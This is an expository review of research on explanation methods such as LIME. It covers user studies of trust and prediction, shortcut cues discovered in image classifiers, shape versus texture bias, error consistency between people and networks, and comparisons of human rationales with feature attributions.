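Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

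The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

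The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each one mentioned this cue.

Ribeiro and colleagues made the husky and wolf classifier bad on purpose, to find out whether the students would notice. People often retell the experiment as if LIME had uncovered the flaw by accident. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions it alongside a horse classifier whose flaw was a surprise, and the difference between the two is easy to miss.

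The flaw was set up in advance, and 60 extra photographs showed without LIME that the classifier relied on snow, so we know the students who named snow were right. Twelve students had already suspected it from the classifier's answers alone. Every student then saw the explanations, so nobody knows how many would have spotted the snow by looking at the ten photographs again.

The experiment also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so trust may have fallen because explanations make people suspicious of any classifier, not because they helped people recognize a bad one. And snow is far easier to spot than some of the cues that Adebayo and colleagues tested later, such as a blurred background.

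### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people with no expertise in machine learning, this time comparing a worse classifier with a better one. The worse one was a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism by the words they contained. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Without the message headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters.

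To estimate how the classifier would do on other text, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. It got only 57.3% of these right, when guessing would get about 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the unhelpful words by hand. This version got fewer newsgroup posts right (88.6%) but more web pages (69.0%). Someone choosing between the two by their accuracy on held-out posts would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

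Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion then judged which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw explanations of both, side by side, for up to six posts, with up to six words per explanation. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from the greedy method that removes influential words one at a time, and the posts were either random or selected by a procedure called submodular pick.

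Submodular pick looks for a small set of posts whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight of word *j* in the explanation of post *i*, the importance of the word is

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ |*W*ᵢⱼ|)

The value of a set of posts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each word counts only once, so a second post with the same explanation adds nothing. Finding the best set would take too long, so the procedure adds one post at a time, always the one that raises the total most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

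The workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. They did best with LIME and submodular pick, and choosing the posts well made a large difference. The greedy method also worked, which shows that an explanation could be quite crude and still be enough for this task. A worker only had to notice that one classifier's lists were full of words like "Posting", and could do so even if the sizes of the coefficients were badly wrong. None of the four versions showed the posts without explanations, although Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on newsgroup data without noticing the problem.

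In a further experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each read explanations of ten posts and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers. After a third round, there were 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a worker's time in total and removed about 200 words when submodular pick chose the posts.

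The repaired classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This improvement is better evidence than a change in trust, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. LIME had listed words that the classifier used, and removing them changed how well it worked. But the repair also relied on the workers' knowledge. They could tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, whereas few people could say which columns of a network-traffic table an intrusion detector should ignore.

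### Predicting the classifier's next answer

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable if people can do this. This standard is less demanding than Lipton's, which requires a person to work through every calculation. Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other methods on two kinds of neural network. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

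The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one type of test, they studied 16 examples with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers for the same new inputs again. In the other type, they saw an input, the network's answer and an altered version of the input, and predicted the answer for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true class.

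The table combines both types of test for LIME. The starting accuracy is an average over the participants in all five methods' groups.

| Data | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME, in points | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 70.7% | +11.3 | 2.4 to 20.1 | 0.014 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to 10.6 | 0.834 |

LIME's result on census records was the only clear improvement among the ten combinations of method and data. It is encouraging but tentative, because ten independent comparisons would produce at least one *p*-value as low as 0.014 about 13% of the time even if none of the methods had any effect. The interval for film reviews is wide enough to include a useful benefit, so the experiment does not show that LIME helps more with tables than with text.

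The type of data might plausibly affect how much LIME helped participants in the tests with altered inputs. These tests replaced words in reviews with other words, whereas LIME only removes words when it perturbs text. For tables, LIME replaces values with other values, which is closer to what the participants had to judge.

In one example, the network classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", the network classified it as negative. LIME's explanation had an intercept of 0.91 and five words with weights below 0.04, so under the surrogate model the review would have stayed clearly positive even with all five words removed. A participant who read the explanation correctly would therefore have predicted the wrong answer.

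Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network gave its answer. LIME had the highest average rating for both census records (5.36) and film reviews (4.78), even though it had hardly helped with the reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted better after explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, they estimate that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. How plausible an explanation seems is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help people predict the classifier.

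### Correct explanations that people cannot use

When participants predict badly, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to use. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making the explanations themselves, without LIME or a trained classifier. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign each line to class A or class B.

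Each line was a random walk with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added at a random place. The walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so the added one was hard to find without help. A coloured band was meant to show which part of the line had decided the class. For one group, the band covered exactly the right part, but for the other three, Baer and colleagues moved it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

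| Share of band in the right place | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Errors in the explanation clearly reduced people's accuracy. On average, it was 14.6 points lower when 70% of the band was in the right place than when all of it was (Cohen's *d* = 0.76, a medium to large effect), and most people in the 70% group did little better than chance. With a 15% error, accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so it is unclear whether an error of that size did any harm.

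Many participants who saw a perfect band still scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, which someone guessing would do about 0.6% of the time. The band showed only the location, so participants still had to notice that the peak or valley beneath it decided the class. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas and not the line.

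Participants who could predict did not always know the rule either. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Still, the result calls for caution about every experiment that uses prediction to measure understanding, including Hase and Bansal's.

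These percentages do not translate into scores for LIME. A LIME list gives each feature a sign, which the band did not, but real classifiers combine many more features than one peak or valley. Baer and colleagues did not test a group without a band, so it is unclear whether a badly placed band misled people or just failed to help them.

Participants judged their own understanding poorly. In the groups with 70% and 55% of the band in the right place, nobody predicted more than 75% of the lines correctly, yet 40% and 37% respectively agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With a perfect band, 59% agreed. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed 90 studies, 60 of which relied on similar self-reports, measuring trust by survey or questionnaire. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey which found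 that user studies often produce conflicting results on how explanations affect trust, understanding and performance.

### Experts who trust the display

Professional experience does not prevent people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census records. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalized additive model, which makes predictions by adding up one curve per feature, so people can inspect each curve directly. The study did not include LIME, but LIME presents its results in a similar chart of numbers for and against an answer.

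Kaur and colleagues had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless software might do with missing values. The displays showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38, but only four of the 11 participants voiced suspicion. One participant saw the jump, admitted not knowing the reason, and decided that it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

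In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw displays with feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable (*p* < 0.001), but they were no less confident in the explanations and rated the model as no less ready for use. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all.

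About two thirds of the participants rated the model favourably for deployment. The displays may not have been the main reason, because both models were about 90% accurate and some participants based their rating on the performance figures. Every participant saw explanations, so the survey cannot show whether people would have been more careful without them.

The survey did find some signs of good judgement. Participants who were more confident that they understood the displays also tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49, and those who had worked with machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model. A lack of training therefore seems to be part of the problem, but even someone who reads a LIME chart accurately would also need to know the kernel width and how LIME made its perturbations, neither of which is on the chart.

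### Cues discovered in real data

Explanations have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. The best-documented case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to count but was responding to the body language of the people around him.

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small parts of an image. Both recognised horses well. The researchers explained the classifiers' answers with layer-wise relevance propagation, not LIME. This method divides the output among the quantities that contributed to it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, and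 the shares add up to the output.

For the neural network, the pixels with the largest shares lay on the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they lay in the lower left corner, on a small tag that gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse pictures. Few people look through thousands of training images, and the tag had gone unnoticed.

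The researchers then tested the tag directly. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's answer but hardly affected the neural network's. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These checks would convince even someone who distrusted the explanation method, because they show the tag's effect on the output. As with the watermarks described earlier, LIME could have covered the tag but not added one.

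The neural network had its own shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its explanations by hand. They found it with a program that groups the explanations of many images by similar patterns. One group of aeroplane pictures stood out because the network was using the padding, the strips added at the edges to make each picture square. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled them strongly affected the network's output.

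With its default settings, LIME would probably have missed this cue, as it can miss a patch of clear blue sky. The case also qualifies the discouraging results of Adebayo and colleagues, because it shows that people can discover a cue they did not suspect. But looking at explanations one at a time had not been enough here, and people needed a comparison across a whole data set.

Similar shortcuts occur in medicine. Zech and colleagues (2018) and DeGrave and colleagues (2021) reported chest X-ray models that used hospital or image markers, and the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the cues that influence medical imaging models. A marker in the corner of an X-ray resembles the horse tag, so a researcher can remove it or add it to another image and see whether the model's answer changes. A scanner's effect may be spread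 over the whole image, like the sepia tone in the earlier example. In that case, a better check is to test the model on X-rays from hospitals where the scanner is not correlated with the diagnosis.

### What European law requires

People affected by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation. In case C-203/22 (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union required explanations of automated decisions to reflect the procedure actually applied. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also establishes a right to an explanation. In September 2025, Günther and colleagues described a continuing debate over how to interpret such rights, including Article 86. They consider it clear, however, that a developer cannot invent an explanation, and that there should ideally be some way to verify or contest it. A LIME list is not invented, because its numbers come from the classifier's real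 outputs, and anyone with access to the classifier and the settings can repeat the calculation. But the list does not describe the procedure applied, since two lenders whose programs reach the same scores by different steps would give a rejected applicant the same list.

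## How people and classifiers differ in cues and errors

Researchers can also give people and classifiers the same items and compare their answers, which doesn't require LIME or any other explanation method. Some experiments make two cues conflict to find out which one decides the answer. Others check whether people and classifiers make mistakes on the same items.

### Shape against texture

In a photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur are both evidence for the label "cat", so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the classifier used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. One of their images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified the original photograph as "tabby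 cat" with probability 0.71 and the altered one as "Indian elephant" with probability 0.64.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns by passing small filters across the image. The researchers tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain, since the networks process an image in a single pass. Participants then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant or clock. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. To make the answers comparable, the researchers converted the networks' 1,000 classes into the same 16.

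People chose the shape in 95.9% of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These shares leave out answers that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the 1,280 images seemed hard for both people and networks.

The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training data. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a random painting, so texture no longer predicted the class. Its shape share rose to 81%. Small details are often enough to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them, but a network of the same design trained and tested on the painted versions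 did so for only 10.0%.

Some later models come much closer to people on this test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape share of 87% for a very large vision transformer, a network that relates all the patches of an image to one another. But a huge training set does not guarantee such a result. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of conflict images to test three versions of OpenCLIP, which had learned from about two billion captioned images. For two of the three, the split between shape and texture did not differ significantly from even.

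### Whether networks rely on texture in ordinary photographs

A classifier may follow texture when the cues conflict and still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that researchers have confused the cue a classifier follows in a conflict with the cues it needs. They also object that the textures transferred onto the conflict images still contain colour and parts of outlines, and that they cover the background as well as the object, so the texture cue takes up more of the picture. The buttons that participants clicked showed silhouettes of the objects, which may have made people more likely to choose shape.

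Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. They cut photographs into nine tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the overall shape, or used 36 tiles to disrupt local shape too. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves most edges, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the resulting images, and the participants' buttons now showed words. The table gives accuracy on these images as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a network trained on images paired with text.

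| | Nine tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling 36 tiles hurt performance the most for both people and models, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Better training reduced this reliance considerably, and CLIP's results were close to those of people. In further tests with ResNet-50, the most important cue depended on the subject matter. Removing colour did the most harm on most of the medical data sets, while the model relied on texture more for satellite and aerial images than for other types of image.

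However, these losses depend on how much useful information each alteration destroys, as well as on which cue the network uses. Shuffling 36 tiles may simply be a more drastic alteration than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on a common scale. They described every image with a fixed set of measurements that did not come from any of the tested networks, then calculated

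*J* = (spread between the categories) / (spread within the categories)

*J* is high when images of the same category lie close together and different categories lie far apart. The damage done by an alteration is 1 − *J*(altered)/*J*(original), so zero means the categories are as easy to separate as before. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from distortion, which disrupts shape. This is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

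The matching may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced tile shuffling with smooth warping and used a different blur. Four of the five CNNs had already done worse with the blur in a preliminary comparison without matched damage. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations and the measurements behind the damage scale.

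Kim and colleagues found further problems with the conflict images. When they asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in them, agreement between the answers was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also point out that the shape share doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape share, 80%, as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

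They therefore built a new test in which each image shows one clear cue, and scored the networks on how highly they ranked the right class among all their classes. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one, almost an even split. But the new test uses different objects for the two cues, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so the result also depends on how easy those objects are to recognise. Unlike the old test, it also doesn't show which cue a network follows when both are present.

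The 2018 result therefore still holds for how people and those four networks handled conflicting cues. It doesn't establish that networks ignore shape in ordinary photographs, and newer experiments differ on how much networks depend on each cue. LIME could not resolve this difference, because covering a patch of an image removes its outlines and texture together.

### Mistakes on the same items

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and make entirely different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which shows how far two classifiers, human or machine, err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone predict. It counts two answers as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong. If the classifiers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

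*c*(expected) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to right and wrong answers:

*κ* = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 photographs and get 80 right. By chance, they should both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they are both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, they agree on 84%, and *κ* is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. If they got the same 20 photographs wrong, *κ* would be 1, and if they never got the same photograph wrong, they would agree on only 60% and *κ* would be −0.25.

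The measure ignores which wrong answer the person and the network each gave. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, the measure counts them as agreeing, although most people would consider the second mistake much stranger.

On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average *κ* was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, an older network from 2012. The networks were far more consistent with one another than with people. ResNet-50 had a *κ* of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, but CORnet-S had a *κ* of only 0.066 with people. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and the CNNs they tested very probably use different strategies.

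They do not claim that classifiers making the same mistakes must use the same strategy. The strategies may still differ, as they did in the two programs that sorted even and odd numbers.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made a larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They recorded 85,120 answers from 90 people on images unlike ordinary training data and compared them with the answers of 52 models. The best models were catching up with people in accuracy on distorted images, but still made different mistakes from people. A Machine Learning for Science post about the results (2022) adds that training on very large data sets helped much more than imitating biological learning.

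Newer networks still differ from people in which images they misclassify. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a set of distorted images designed for models trained on web-scale data, reports error consistency between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45. This is higher than the 0.068 for ResNet-50, but the values come from different images, so the difference does not measure progress.

### How reliable the measure is

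Error consistency depends on the small number of items that people or networks get wrong, which makes it noisy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, estimated this noise for the 2021 data. They repeatedly drew random samples from the recorded answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores each time. People remained more consistent with one another than with the models. But the uncertainty ranges of models next to each other in the ranking always overlapped, so many claims that one model's errors are more like a person's than another's are not reliable. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any model ranked second to tenth could have been second on this measure.

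Unequal accuracy also limits *κ*. In one of the 2020 experiments, people recognised 75% of silhouettes on average and the CNNs 54%. At those accuracies, expected agreement is 52%, and observed agreement cannot exceed 79% because the accuracies differ by 21 percentage points. The highest possible *κ* is therefore (0.79 − 0.52)/0.48, or about 0.56. Two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a network, and Klein and colleagues expect human pairs to score higher for that reason alone. Part of the gap between people and machines may therefore come from the difference in accuracy.

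A classifier that makes no mistakes has a *κ* of zero with anyone who makes some, so a very accurate network could look less human simply because it is better at the task.

When two classifiers are equally accurate, *κ* is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time. A value of 0.331 would correspond to copying about a third of the answers. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%. With 400 items, the uncertainty range for *κ* can still be about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data.

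### Patterns that people do not notice

Some cues that help a classifier are invisible to people. A tiny, carefully chosen change can turn an image into an adversarial example, which looks the same to a person but makes a network give the wrong class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether these changes contain useful information. They altered training images until a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with those classes. Most of the new labels would look wrong to a person. For example, a clear photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat".

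They then trained a new network on only these images. It classified about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. The network could not have learned this from the visible objects in the training images, because those objects did not match the labels. The faint alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and predict their classes.

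When LIME covers a dog's head, it also covers any faint pattern in the same patch. A large coefficient for that patch may look like evidence that the network recognised the head, even if the network mainly used a pattern that no viewer would notice.

People can anticipate some of the strange labels that classifiers give to images. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people abstract patterns that networks confidently classify as familiar objects. In the first experiment, participants guessed which of two labels the machine had chosen and were right 74% of the time. The networks' answers therefore made some sense to people, although choosing between two labels is much easier than coming up with one. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) later found that agreement between people and networks was weaker and more variable than this, and that it depended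 on the images and the labels offered.

### Which things seem alike

Researchers can also test which things people find similar with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. They can derive a network's choice from the numbers it uses internally to represent the images. Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, compared the properties that best accounted for these choices. Meaning, such as whether something is an animal, mattered most for people, and visual properties did for the networks.

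Training can reduce this difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fitted a model to human similarity judgements, used it to generate judgements for many more images, and then trained other vision models to match those judgements. The trained models agreed better with people and also did better on several tasks with unfamiliar images. The second result is more informative, because the models were trained directly to agree with people.

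Such a model might still make different mistakes from people, because different measures of similarity need not agree. CORnet-S scored very well on Brain-Score, which partly measures how well a model predicts the activity of neurons, yet its mistakes resembled ResNet-50's far more than people's. In a related test, Jiang and colleagues used models to predict the brain scans of eight people who had looked at photographs. Blurring the images given to the models made the predictions worse, but less so for vision transformers than for CNNs. This result concerns robustness and does not show that vision transformers classify images as people do.

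### People and language models on text

Comparisons on text have often focused on accuracy. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and paid online workers sort tweets and news articles, for example by topic or stance. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and language models have improved greatly since.

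The researchers used trained annotators' labels as the correct answers, so the result means that the model agreed with those annotators more often than another group of people did. It does not show whether the same texts were difficult for the model and the annotators, or whether both relied on the same words. A model could learn that certain phrases usually express support and still misclassify a sarcastic tweet that any annotator would understand.

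Error consistency could answer the first question. Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a version for language models, which, as Klein and colleagues explain, compares the actual answers instead of only whether they are right. Two different wrong answers therefore no longer count as agreement. Goel and colleagues found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, but this finding is about the models' similarity to one another, not to people.

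### What makes a comparison fair

People and machines may give different answers because of the test rather than because they classify differently. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. It observes that researchers readily question whether a language model's successes reflect competence, but rarely whether its failures reflect a lack of it.

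Firestone proposes that, for a fair comparison, researchers should give machines the limits that people have, give people the limits that machines have, and adapt the task so that it tests the same ability in both.

People cannot see the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, so they never had the chance to use them. The experiment shows that people and the network use different cues, but part of the reason may be that the network receives finer detail. A fairer test would first remove the detail that people cannot see from the images.

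The second condition supports Zhou and Firestone's design. A network must choose from a fixed list of labels even when an image resembles none of them, whereas a person can say that it looks like static. Giving people a list as well removed much of the apparent difference. The brief displays in the shape and texture experiments also put machine-like limits on people, but they may hide abilities that people would show with more time to look.

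The third condition is whether human or machine performance determines which items are tested. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered the share of people who recognised it by 0.71 on average, while the equivalent drop for computer vision programs was 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack. When later researchers chose images at the point where a network stopped recognising them, the drop was fairly large for the network and small for people. The original difference had depended on using images at the limit of human recognition.

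The selection of images could also affect the work on shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues built their conflict images only from pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, which may have favoured cues that this type of network uses. People have also seen many drawings and paintings, while the networks had learned mainly from photographs, so some of the networks' trouble with outlines and silhouettes may come from unfamiliarity with such images. ResNet-50's shape share was much higher after training on painted images, which fits this explanation.

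Tests of language models raise similar problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often receive instructions and practice trials, while a model may have to answer without any examples. A model may also assign the correct answer a high probability but fail because it does not answer in the required format. Giving people and models the same instructions and examples would help separate such failures from a real difference in how they classify text.

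The difference in mistakes is better supported, because it appeared across the 17 kinds of altered image in the 2021 data and remained when Klein and colleagues allowed for noise. But the evidence comes mainly from altered images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time in the 2020 study, and only two people took part. There were so few mistakes to compare that error consistency reveals little about whether people and networks differ on the photographs the networks were trained to classify.

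## Comparing human reasons with feature attributions

A person and a classifier can give the same answer for different reasons. To compare the reasons, researchers ask people to mark the words or image regions behind their judgement. These marks are called human rationales, and researchers score a feature attribution by how well it matches them. The score measures the attribution's plausibility to people, not its faithfulness to the classifier, because it doesn't test the attribution against the classifier's behaviour.

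### Marks on images and text

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments using questions about photographs, such as how many players are visible. Participants saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it with the mouse. In the version that worked best, they also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough of the picture for someone else to answer the question. A second group scored 78.7% with these partly sharpened pictures and 80.0% with the originals.

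The researchers compared the sharpened regions with the attention maps of two networks, which show how much weight a network gives to each part of the image. They divided each map into a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the cells, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlation averaged 0.62 between two people but only 0.25 to 0.26 between a person and a network. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer matched people more closely than the networks did, with a correlation of 0.50.

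That program benefited from people's tendency to concentrate on the middle of a picture. A map that favoured the centre had a correlation of 0.46 with people's maps. When Das and colleagues left out the human maps that resembled this centre map, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best network's to 0.11. The networks' maps therefore had only a little in common with people's beyond a preference for the centre.

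In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative and highlighted the words that led them to their answers. The attention weights of neural networks that read in both directions matched these highlights most closely, and the match was weaker for longer reviews. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that similarity to human attention correlated with better performance for two older types of network, but not for XLNet, which performed best.

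These studies used attention weights, but *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) also scored LIME. Three crowd workers classified each of about 20,000 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. If most chose hate speech or offensive, two or three workers marked words that could justify that choice. They marked an average of about 5.5 words per post, so Mathew and colleagues used LIME's top five words as its explanation.

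Three measures of plausibility compare the words LIME picks with the words people marked. Token F1 is high only if people marked most of LIME's words and LIME found most of the words they marked. IOU F1 compares whole passages and counts a match only if the words two passages share make up more than half of the words that appear in at least one of them. If a person marks a four-word phrase and LIME picks only two adjacent words from it, the overlap is exactly half, so the pair doesn't count as a match. AUPRC uses LIME's full ranking of words and is high when the words people marked come near the top.

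The table gives LIME's scores for two networks, each trained with and without the human marks. Training with the marks pushed the networks' attention weights towards the marked words.

| Classifier | Token F1 | IOU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.468 | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, trained with marks | 0.452 | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
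| Recurrent network | 0.386 | 0.162 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent network, trained with marks | 0.407 | 0.174 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |

For BERT, training with the marks improved LIME's scores on the removal tests but made its explanations slightly less like people's. For the recurrent network, the same training raised all three plausibility scores and the comprehensiveness score. The differences are small, but they give no reason to treat agreement between LIME's explanations and people's as a substitute for testing the classifier.

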